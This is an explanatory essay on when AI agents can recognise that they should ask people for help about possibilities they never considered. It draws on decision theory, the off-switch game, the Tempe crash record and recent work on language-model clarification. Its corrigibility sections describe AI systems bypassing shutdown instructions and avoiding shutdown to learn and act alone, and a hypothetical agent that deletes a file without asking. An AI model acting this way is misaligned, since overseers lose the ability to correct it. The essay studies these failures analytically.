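# Can an AI agent's own signals tell it to ask for help about possibilities it has not considered?

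## What does it mean for an error to lie outside an agent's hypothesis space?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or steering a car. Most agents can also stop and consult a person. If a person approves every step, the agent saves little work, so usually the agent decides when to ask, acting when it is confident and asking when it is not. This works only to the extent that the agent is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The hard cases are mistakes caused by something the agent's beliefs leave out entirely.

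Suppose a company tells an agent to clear old files from a shared drive. For each file, the agent weighs two possibilities: nobody needs the file any more, or a colleague still uses it. Nobody has opened one of the files for a very long time, so the agent concludes that nobody needs it and deletes it. But the file was under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve documents because of a lawsuit. The agent never considered a legal hold, which is different from considering one and judging it unlikely. The agent was confident because nobody had opened the file, but a file that the company keeps only for a court would also be expected to go unopened.

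### Hypothesis spaces, and what happens when the truth is missing from one

An agent's hypothesis space is the set of possibilities that its beliefs range over. Here it has two members, "unneeded" and "still used by a colleague". The prior is the probability the agent gives each member before it looks at the evidence, and the posterior is the probability it gives each one afterwards. Bayes' law connects them. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

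P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e),

where P(e) is the sum of P(e | h) · P(h) over every hypothesis in the space.

A hypothesis missing from the space has no prior, so no evidence can raise its probability. Dividing by P(e) can also hide how surprising the evidence is. Suppose the agent finds the file in a folder named after a court case, and that this is equally unlikely whether nobody needs the file or a colleague uses it. The equal likelihoods cancel in the division, so the posteriors still add up to one and are the same as the priors. The surprise shows up only as a low P(e), the probability of the evidence under everything the agent believes, so an agent that consults only its posteriors will miss it.

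*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls a problem realizable if the prior gives the truth at least some probability. If the truth is nowhere in the hypothesis space, the space is misspecified. *Embedded Agency* points out that even then, an agent that follows Bayes' law can never predict much worse than any single hypothesis it holds. Its total shortfall, on a logarithmic score, is at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior. But this bound compares the agent only with hypotheses it already has. Without realizability, the posterior can swing back and forth forever, stated probabilities may not match how often things happen, and estimates of something as simple as an average can be arbitrarily bad. Misspecification is not unusual, because an agent smaller than its world cannot represent every way the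 world might be.

More data of the same kind does not help much either. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare the best possible predictor, the best predictor in the hypothesis space, and the predictor a learner finds from its data. They use "approximation uncertainty" for doubt about how close the learned predictor is to the best one in the space, and more data tends to reduce it. "Model uncertainty" concerns the gap between the best predictor in the space and the best possible one. This gap comes from the choice of space, so data cannot close it while the space stays fixed. Longer access logs would make the file-clearing agent better at telling unneeded files from used ones, but it would still delete files under legal hold.

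### Three failures that look alike

From the outside, a wrongly deleted file is a wrongly deleted file. The agent could have got there in three quite different ways.

**The agent cannot represent the possibility.** A program that records only each file's name, owner and date cannot represent that a file is under a legal hold. Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, reserves the word "unaware" for agents that lack the basic resources to entertain a thought at all. His example is a man from an isolated tribe who has no concept of a kangaroo. He does not believe that kangaroos live in a certain region, or doubt it, or suspend judgment about it. He may not know that there is a question to consider, and even careful reasoning with the concepts he has will not give him the missing one.

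**It could represent the possibility but never considers it.** This is the usual case for agents that run on a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Asked what a legal hold is, such a model will give a decent explanation. Clearing files, the same model may never bring the subject up. Its hypothesis space is implicit: nobody wrote down a list of possibilities, and what counts is whatever the model brings to bear on the decision in front of it. (How often current models miss things in this way is an empirical matter, with benchmarks of its own.)

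**The agent considers the possibility but gives it the wrong probability.** The agent considers whether this file is under a legal hold, judges that it almost certainly isn't, and is wrong. This error lies inside the hypothesis space. Evidence can correct it, and the agent can work out what it would gain by checking.

The discussion below covers only errors that come from "unrepresented possibilities", meaning possibilities that an agent cannot represent or never considers. *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's philosophical study of reasoning with unknown possibilities, defines an agent as aware of a possibility in a given decision if it could factor that possibility into the decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. On this definition, a missing concept and plain absent-mindedness both count as limited awareness, and Steele and Stefánsson think the line between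 them is far from sharp. For example, when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the effect of burning coal on the climate played no part in the decision. Scientists had already discovered that human activity could warm the planet, but this became common knowledge only in the 1970s. It is hard to say whether the people who chose hydropower lacked the idea or merely failed to think of it, and the difference did not affect the quality of their reasoning.

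The remedy depends on whether an agent is unable to represent a possibility or just hasn't considered it. Further reflection might lead a language model to consider legal holds, but it cannot do so for the program with three fields. Elliott notes that writers have used "awareness" for at least four things: being able to entertain a possibility, consciously attending to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it in a given time. People often talk past one another as a result. The language model can entertain the legal hold but has not considered it, so it is aware of the hold in the first sense but not in the third.

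Never having considered a possibility is also different from giving it probability zero. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), an introduction to the economic literature on the subject, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In related work, Schipper turns the distinction into a test on choices. An event is "null" for a decision maker if what would happen under it makes no difference to her choices. If she is certain that there is no legal hold, "there is a hold" is null but "there is no hold" is not, because she would bet heavily on it. If she is unaware of legal holds, both are null, because she has no view to bet on.

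### Noticing that something is wrong, and knowing what

An agent could avoid the mistake without thinking of the legal hold, if it sensed that something about the file seemed wrong and asked. Noticing that something is wrong is a separate task from knowing what is wrong, and much of the debate is about whether an agent can do the first without the second.

In some settings, an agent's own signals can tell it that it has not considered the right possibility. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm that learns what a person wants from how the person pushes it. In their opening example, the person wants the arm to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's hypotheses about what the person might care about don't include distance to the table. Earlier methods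 treat the push as evidence about which hypothesis is right. In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot also estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains the push. If they all explain it badly, the robot can conclude that it does not understand the push, but it cannot tell that the table is the reason. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when a push comes from a wish outside the robot's hypothesis space but still fits one of its hypotheses fairly well, because the robot then treats the difference as noise.

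*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) describes an agent that learns from an expert and checks whether the expert's latest message is consistent with the earlier ones. When certain messages cannot be reconciled, the agent infers that it is missing a variable. It does not know the variable's name, so it asks the expert.

Both systems detect the error because a person is already pushing or talking, and what that person does or says doesn't fit their hypotheses. The file-clearing agent gets no such input before it deletes the file, and the access log is consistent with the file being unneeded.

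### Where the request for help comes from

A self-assessed trigger is a rule for asking for help that depends only on the agent's own beliefs, internal signals and observations. One example is "ask if the chance that a colleague needs the file is above a certain level". Another is "ask if this file looks unlike any file seen before", since the agent judges the likeness.

An outside trigger is a request for review that does not come from the agent's own assessment. The company might require the records manager to sign off on every deletion from the legal department's folders, or might review the agent's work every Friday, or audit deletions at random. A manager might happen to glance at the log and step in. A fixed rule counts as an outside trigger even when the agent's own software carries it out, because the rule applies regardless of what the agent believes about the file.

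### The Tempe crash

Safety engineers face the same problem when they write specifications. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses the term "open context" for an environment that nobody can specify completely enough to define the right behavior for every set of conditions. Public roads are the standard example, and for one fatal crash on a public road there is an unusually full record of the possibilities the software allowed for.

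On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The main source is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

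The software sorted each object it detected into a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" for an unknown object. It then predicted a path from the goal typical of that class, together with the object's earlier positions. If the class changed, the software dropped the earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as standing still. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still predict that such a person would cross, from her observed speed, but only while it continuously classified her as a pedestrian. It never once did. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence:

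| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
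| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

From 5.2 seconds on, nearly every time the software changed the pedestrian's classification, it treated her as a new, stationary object with no history. Whenever a classification lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would move along the left lane with the traffic. In no line of the table did it predict that she would walk across the road, although she was doing so the whole time.

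The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do because the company worried about false alarms. An alert to the human operator sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The system could hand control back to the operator based on its own assessment, for example after a sensor fault or when the car was about to leave the mapped route. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, it had done so about 19 minutes before the crash, and the operator took control three seconds later. As the car approached the pedestrian, the system reported no sensor or system failure.

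The Tempe crash was only partly a case of a missing possibility. The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong predictions, each a different kind of failure. The software did not include crossing midblock among a pedestrian's possible goals, which was a gap in what it could expect. Its failure to classify the pedestrian correctly was an ordinary misjudgment, since the class "pedestrian" existed. It also dropped her earlier positions, discarding evidence it had already collected. Perhaps most instructively, the software several times labeled her "other", marking the object as unidentified, which is a rudimentary form of noticing without knowing. Its designers had tied that label to the assumption that the object would stay put.

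People knew about the possibility that the software lacked. Uber trained its operators for jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing midblock. The operator was the outside trigger, and she failed too. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it named Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The gap in the software was not hard to narrow once people knew about it. Uber's later software, which also included other changes, kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber reported that in a simulation of the crash, this version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before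 the original moment of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it.

### The question in its strict form

An agent may decide when to ask for help using a rule that depends only on its own beliefs, internal signals and observations. Can any such rule lead the agent to ask before it acts when its error comes from a possibility it does not represent?

An agent that asks before every action satisfies this trivially, so the rule must also be selective. The agent must ask more often when it has missed a relevant possibility than when it has not, and it must limit unnecessary questions, meaning requests for help when acting without help would have been right. The usefulness of asking also depends on who answers. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes unknown unknowns as gaps that neither the user nor the system has yet represented as a question. If the manager has not thought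 of legal holds either, they will answer yes to "May I delete this?"

Some proposed answers try to build doubt into the agent's beliefs. The agent could be uncertain whether its own probabilities or models are right, which is called second-order uncertainty. It could also reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the listed possibilities is true", though *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024) reports that such hypotheses are widely thought defective. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) contrasts an agent that never questions its current beliefs, no matter how many earlier ones it has had to abandon, with one that suspects its beliefs are incomplete but cannot say how. Steele and Stefánsson hold that people already do something like this when they learn in which situations they are likely to have overlooked something, even though they cannot predict what.

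Other proposals aim to improve the agent's signals. Better calibration would make an agent's stated confidence more closely match how often it is right. Novelty detection would flag inputs that differ from those the agent saw in training, and a test for misfit would flag observations that none of its hypotheses explains well. In some formal models, an agent may consult a mentor, a human whose answer it then follows, and researchers can try to prove, under stated assumptions, that it asks in time. The remaining answer is that no signal of the agent's own is enough, so help must be triggered at least partly by fixed rules, schedules, random audits and people who step in without being asked.

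## Why can an agent's own calculation tell it not to ask?

A standard rule in decision theory is to ask a question when the benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. An agent can calculate that benefit from its own beliefs, so the rule is a self-assessed trigger. It improves on "ask when unsure" because it accounts for how harmful a mistake would be. But an agent that follows it perfectly can still delete a file under legal hold without asking anyone.

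### What a question is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before acting. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of an action a: its payoff in each situation the agent considers possible, weighted by the probability the agent gives that situation. An agent that acts now picks the action with the highest EU. An agent that asks first hears some answer y, updates its beliefs by Bayes' law, and picks the best action in light of y. The value of the question is the difference between the two:

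VoI = Σ P(y) · max EU(a | y) − max EU(a),

where the sum runs over the possible answers and each maximum is over the available actions. If asking has a cost, the agent asks only when VoI is larger than that cost.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of information (VoI) is never negative. An agent that has heard the answer can still do whatever it would have done without it, so by its own estimate a free answer cannot leave it worse off on average. According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), the proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that it is certain it will update by Bayes' law, and that learning changes neither its options nor its payoffs. All the probabilities are the agent's own, including the probability of hearing each answer.

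For the file-clearing agent, suppose the numbers are these:

| | Unneeded | Used by a colleague | Under legal hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the agent gives it | 0.998 | 0.002 | (not considered) |
| True chance | 0.988 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Payoff from deleting | +1 | −20 | −1,000 |
| Payoff from leaving the file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given the agent's beliefs, deleting the file has an expected value of 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 20 = 0.958, and leaving it has a value of 0. With a perfectly reliable answer, the agent would delete an unneeded file and leave a colleague's alone, which has an expected value of 0.998. The answer is therefore worth 0.998 − 0.958 = 0.04. If asking takes manager time valued at 0.1, the agent deletes the file without asking.

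This is sensible given what the agent believes. The rule also depends on the stakes. If the loss from deleting a colleague's file were more than 50 instead of 20, the agent would ask, even though it would be just as confident as before.

With the true chances, including that of a legal hold, deleting is worth 0.988 − 0.04 − 10 = −9.052. An agent that knew about legal holds and how common they are would leave the file, for a payoff of 0. If it could also get a full answer, it would delete the file only when nobody needed it and no hold applied, which is worth 0.988.

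The value of awareness is the expected gain from considering previously unrepresented possibilities when choosing. Here it is 0 − (−9.052) = 9.052. For the aware agent, the value of information is a further 0.988, well above the cost of asking. If the unaware agent asked and the manager told it everything, it would gain 9.052 + 0.988 = 10.04. The unaware agent valued that question at only 0.04, about 1/250 of that gain.

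The error arises because the agent calculates the value of asking by summing over only the answers it expects, so an unexpected answer such as "Leave that one, it's under legal hold" adds nothing. Doing the sum more carefully would not help, but if the agent gave the hold a probability of even 0.00006, the question would be worth 0.1.

### Awareness and information trade off

The economist John Quiggin shows in *The value of information and the value of awareness* (2013) that, under certain conditions, the two values add up to a constant, so when one is larger the other is smaller.

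His proof for two states is short. A decision maker picks a pair of incomes (y₁, y₂), the first to be received in state 1 and the second in state 2. The states are equally likely, and the set of available pairs is convex and treats both states alike. Let y* be the most she can get in one state if she accepts nothing in the other, and let ȳ be the most she can guarantee in both. There are three cases:

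- If she is aware only of state 1, she picks (y*, 0) and receives y*/2 on average.
- If she is aware of both states but doesn't know which will occur, she picks (ȳ, ȳ) and receives ȳ.
- If she learns the state before choosing, she receives y*.

The value of awareness is ȳ − y*/2 and the value of information is y* − ȳ. Their sum is y*/2, because ȳ cancels. Only ȳ depends on the shape of the choice set, so the shape affects how the total is divided between the two but not the total itself.

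Quiggin sets y* to 2, which makes the total 1. If every extra dollar in one state costs a dollar in the other, ȳ is 1, awareness is worth nothing and information is worth 1. At the other extreme, she can get close to 2 in both states. Once she has thought of the neglected state, guarding against it costs almost nothing and she has little left to learn, so nearly all the gain comes from awareness.

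For any number of states, Quiggin's formula for the total is Σ πₛ(1 − πₛ)y*ₛ, where y*ₛ is the best payoff available in state s, and πₛ is both the probability that s occurs and the probability that s is the one state the decision maker is aware of. With two equally likely states and y* = 2, the total is again 1. (The working paper puts y* at 1 here, which must be a slip, since the formula would then give one half.) In the abstract of the journal version, Quiggin (2016) says that the total is independent of the choice set "except for scale effects".

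The assumption that the unaware agent knows of only one state matters a great deal. An agent like that always goes for the best payoff in its one state, whatever else is on offer, so its result never varies. The file-clearing agent knows of two states, and the total can change. Give it a third option, moving the file to an archive, which pays 0.9 if nobody needs the file and 0 otherwise. The unaware agent still deletes. An aware agent would now archive the file, so the value of awareness rises to 9.941 and the value of information falls to 0.099. The total is still 10.04. (The aware agent would no longer ask either, since the question is now worth slightly less than it costs.)

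But a cautious, reversible option can partly substitute for awareness. Suppose archiving has a payoff of 0.97 instead. The unaware agent now also archives the file, solely because of the small chance that a colleague needs it. Archiving is worth 0.968 to the agent, and deleting is worth 0.958. Archiving also protects it from a legal hold it has never thought of, so the value of awareness drops to zero and the total drops to 0.03. Quiggin notes something similar in a different model, where unawareness is a failure to tell two states apart. In his symmetric example, an unaware person who considers only options with the same payoff in both states chooses as an aware person would.

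When the value of information looks low to the agent, it can't use the theorem to conclude that the value of awareness is high and that it should ask. In the theorem, the value of information is what a fully aware agent would gain from an answer (0.988 in the original example), and the file-clearing agent has no access to that number. It also can't calculate the constant, which depends on payoffs in states it has not considered.

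### The off-switch game

In AI safety, the value of information is best known from an argument that uncertain machines will let people correct them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her, U, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her decision. She knows U, and lets the robot act only if U is not negative. Otherwise she switches it off.

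Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains the robot

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the good the robot would forgo by switching itself off without asking. The second is the harm it would risk by acting without asking. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same reasoning underlies the theorem on the value of information, with the human's decision as the answer.

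Neth takes an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will approve with probability 0.6, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob's range is −10 to 90 instead, it is 90 percent sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is then only slightly better, worth 40.5 compared with 40 for booking outright.

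For the file-clearing agent, Δ is the smaller of 0.998 and 0.04, so it is 0.04, the same value the question had before. If asking had no drawbacks, the agent would ask because of the colleague, and the manager could still reply that the file is under legal hold. An agent can catch an error from outside its hypothesis space by asking for an unrelated reason, which is a point in favor of machines that are uncertain about what people want. The file-clearing agent doesn't ask because the drawbacks of asking outweigh the 0.04 it expects to gain.

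The game belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines the assumptions that asking has no downside, that the game lasts one round, and that the human never makes mistakes. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be so annoying that nobody would use it. When asking has a downside, the robot's best policy will sometimes be to take an action of uncertain value without asking.

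Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss the last of these, giving the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. They also show that making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve every problem. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. With more doubt than that, it had a stronger incentive to wait but got less done. Neth adds that some agents would turn down even free answers. An agent might do this if it gives extra weight to worst cases and thinks the evidence could mislead it, or if it is not certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

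### When the robot is wrong about what it is uncertain about

The robot in the off-switch game doesn't know U, but its beliefs about U are sound. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecified models to future work. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built small games to see what happens when the model contains an error.

In Carey's games, what the human wants depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ, and the AI system has to infer it. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one case out of ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the system calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The faulty system is uncertain about θ, as its designers intended, but it assigns zero probability to its formula being wrong.

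The faulty system rates the risky action above the safe one whatever it believes about θ, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice, and it calculates that asking her has zero value. A faulty formula and θ = 1 coincide in 5 percent of cases, and the human loses 50 in each. This average loss of 2.5 is more than she can gain in all the other cases, since no outcome is worth more than 2 to her. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the system expects zero from shutting down and either 2 or 54 from carrying on.

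Carey then made one change, hard-coding the system to shut down when told. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown afterwards. She gets 1 if the system works and 0 if it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. This is an outside trigger, since the shutdown no longer depends on the system agreeing to it. But it works only if the system cannot get around it. When Carey gave the faulty system a path that bypassed the place where it could receive the instruction, the system took that path and the human again lost 50. He concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small, separate piece of code that engineers can verify and that the system has no incentive to remove.

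Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot test its own model by first following human orders for a while and checking how well the model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, the robot defers from then on. Carey's counterexample is a system that cannot distinguish two actions, one better than the other. The human chooses the better action every time, but the system records it under a label that covers both, so it finds that its predictions are perfect. When the trial period ends, it carries out the worse action forever. The check fails because the system compares its predictions with observations recorded in the same faulty categories.

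*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes deference out of the agent's cost-benefit calculation. It proves that, across a class of environments with a shutdown action and a way to tamper with rewards, no agent that maximizes a single stream of reward can meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction. It proposes giving safety its own rewards and ranking them strictly above the task reward, so that no amount of task success can outweigh them.

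### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Another objection to the off-switch argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts with an AI that considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, equally likely to be the right one. When it begins to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button, it infers that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50 percent each. If no plan does well on both, the AI may do best to shut down and let the humans pursue the right one, since they know which it is and the AI doesn't.

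So far this agrees with the off-switch game, but the AI has another option. It can avoid the shutdown, keep studying the humans until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function itself. If it is better at pursuing it than they are, it will prefer to do so. If any uncertainty remains that no observation can settle, the AI averages over the remaining possibilities and acts on the average, just as if it were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this possibility. In their game the human's decision is the only source of information, and they warned that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those, and decide alone.

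The file-clearing agent can also become less likely to ask as it learns more, even if it isn't resisting anyone. Suppose it searches the colleagues' email for mentions of the file, finds none, and lowers its estimate of the chance that someone uses the file from 0.002 to 0.0002. This lowers the value it calculates for asking from 0.04 to 0.004. What it has learned is true, but the legal hold still applies.

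Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange in which Russell answered the objection. He holds that the AI would let people switch it off because, as the original paper argues, it starts from a weak prior, one that commits it to very little, and converges only gradually. He also thinks critics undervalue the step from writing down human values to writing a procedure that learns them. He compares this to writing a correct algorithm for the square root of a trillion-digit number, which is progress even though nobody can work out the answer in their head. Yudkowsky agreed that this is progress toward an AI that wants the right things, but replied that it doesn't help with shutdown if the procedure learns the wrong things, because the AI will then pursue those and see no reason to stop.

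Both sides agree that an agent with the right prior could safely stop asking. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* blames the problem on misspecification, arguing that the robot can cope with an irrational human if it knows exactly how she is irrational and its prior covers what she really values. If the truth is in the hypothesis space, an agent that has learned everything it can has little need to ask, and not asking does no harm. Arbital likewise says that a prior that reliably led to the right values would reduce the whole problem to building an AI with that prior. They disagree about whether anyone can write such a prior. Carey doubts it, because an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and reasoning over all of that is intractable.

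Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the kind of agent the critics would want instead. It would regard itself as unfinished and its own calculations as possibly mistaken, and would not treat this as just another uncertainty to average over. When the page was written, nobody had formalized this idea.

### A language-model agent that prices its questions

The value of information has also become a working method for language models. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a model carry out the calculation before each turn of a conversation:

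1. The model receives a set of candidates for what the user wants or what is true, and gives each a probability.
2. It generates a handful of questions with a limited range of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts the answer it would get if each candidate were the true one, and combines these predictions into a probability for each answer.
4. It imagines hearing each answer, estimates the probabilities of the candidates again, and works out how good its best action would then be.
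5. It averages over the answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. If the best question comes out above zero, the model asks it and starts over. Otherwise it acts.

Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, using two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The table below shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in one test that mixed animal guessing with medical diagnosis. A correct guess earned 1 and a correct diagnosis earned 10. The alternative in each row is whichever did best, after tuning, at that penalty for asking.

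| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score of the value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The method has the practical advantage of needing no tuning, since the best alternative changes with the cost of asking. It lost at the two highest costs, and at 0.20 the total cost of its questions exceeded what they gained. With GPT-4.1 at the lowest cost, a fixed quota of up to 20 questions did slightly better than the calculation, 14.40 against 14.14.

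The clearest benefit of the value-of-information method is that it accounts for stakes. In one medical dialogue, the confidence rule would have stopped asking questions at 90 percent confidence in irritable bowel syndrome, which was the wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information method estimated the next question's value at 0.70, far above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so it continued and reached the correct diagnosis, constipation, after the thirteenth question.

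The people who set up the tests chose the candidates. The prompts list the 100 animals or the 15 diseases, and the right answer is one of them. For flights, the candidates are preferences over eight preset features such as price and number of stops. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they used predefined actions and questions, to study when to ask separately from what to ask. So the problem is realizable by construction, and the results can't show how well the method works when the truth is not among the candidates. A patient with a sixteenth disease would get questions chosen for how well they separate the other fifteen. A designer could let the model draw up its own list of candidates, but the method would still assign no value to finding out about anything the model had left off.

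Training offers a way to do without a list. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask customers follow-up questions on behalf of an agent in simulated customer service. The customer's true goal is known during training, and each question is rewarded according to how much the answer raises the probability the model gives to that goal. The model can therefore be rewarded for a question that reveals something it had thought very unlikely. Average success rose from 15.4 to 17.8 percent, and improved both in the retail tasks the model trained on and in airline tasks it had never seen. But the model decides whether to ask only after it has seen the result of the agent's latest action. This is soon enough when a search returns nothing, but too late when the agent has already deleted a file.

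## Can an agent allow for possibilities it cannot name?

The file-clearing agent puts a low value on asking because it is sure that "unneeded" and "used by a colleague" are the only possibilities. The obvious fix is to make it less sure. People routinely allow for problems they can't describe yet, as when someone renovating an old house sets aside extra money. An agent that decides by calculation has to express that allowance in numbers, and it has to choose them so that it asks about some files and not others.

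### Doubt about the models it already has

One way to make the agent less sure is second-order uncertainty. Suppose it has two models of how people use the shared drive. One puts the chance that a colleague needs the file at 0.001, the other at 0.003. The agent isn't sure which to trust, so it gives each a probability of one half. For a possibility s and models m,

P(s) = Σ P(m) · P(s | m), so

if P(s | m) = 0 for every m, then P(s) = 0.

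The first line averages the models into a single distribution over the same possibilities. The chance that a colleague needs the file is 0.002, the same as before the agent began to doubt itself. Expected utilities depend only on these averages, so deleting is still worth 0.958 and asking about the file is still worth 0.04. The second line covers the legal hold. Neither model includes it, so its average probability is zero, and adding more models that omit it would not change that.

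Second-order uncertainty does affect how the agent learns. An agent unsure whether a probability is 0.001 or 0.003 will change its estimate more readily than one certain that it is 0.002, so asking about one file can also teach it something about the next. But it expects to learn only which of its models is better.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) explains that a set of probability functions reduces to a single one if each member has its own prior, and otherwise remains a set. So instead of averaging its models, an agent could leave them unweighted and judge each action by the model that gives it the lowest value. Deleting would then be worth 0.937 and asking 0.06, which is still less than the 0.1 penalty for asking. This approach makes the agent more cautious about colleagues but no more aware of legal holds.

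### A hypothesis with no content

A more direct fix is to give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Barnard argued to the statistician Leonard Savage that probabilities add up to one only if the list of possibilities is complete, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. His remarks were first published in 1962 and reprinted as *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a catch-all in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind but, according to Wenmackers and Romeijn, advised against giving it a numerical probability.

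His caution is easy to understand because an agent that learns by Bayes' law needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" does not specify that probability.

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one.

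Suppose she had also given the catch-all a probability of 1 percent and split the rest equally between the two kitchens. What should she believe about the catch-all now? It depends on how likely five positives would be if neither of her hypotheses were true:

| Assumed chance of five positives under the catch-all | Probability of the catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% |
| 1 in 32 | 66% |
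| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% |

The same evidence can make the catch-all nearly certain or nearly impossible, and she has no basis for choosing a row.

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose leaving both numbers blank, an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. The inspector can still compare the hypotheses she has named, because the unknowns cancel when she divides one probability by another. If she started with equal priors, a careless kitchen is now more than three million times as likely as a careful one. Then she realizes that the test strips might be contaminated, which would make every test come back positive. She takes this new hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it the prior it would have had from the start, and finds it about 3,000 times as likely as a careless kitchen. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers discover a disease, and doctors add it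 as a named hypothesis and narrow "some unknown disease" to whatever is left.

So the scheme covers what she should do with a new idea once she has it, but not when she should look for one. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the decision to introduce a hypothesis as external to their model, though they note that evidence that is very improbable under every named hypothesis may prompt it. They also accept that the resulting beliefs are conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses under consideration.

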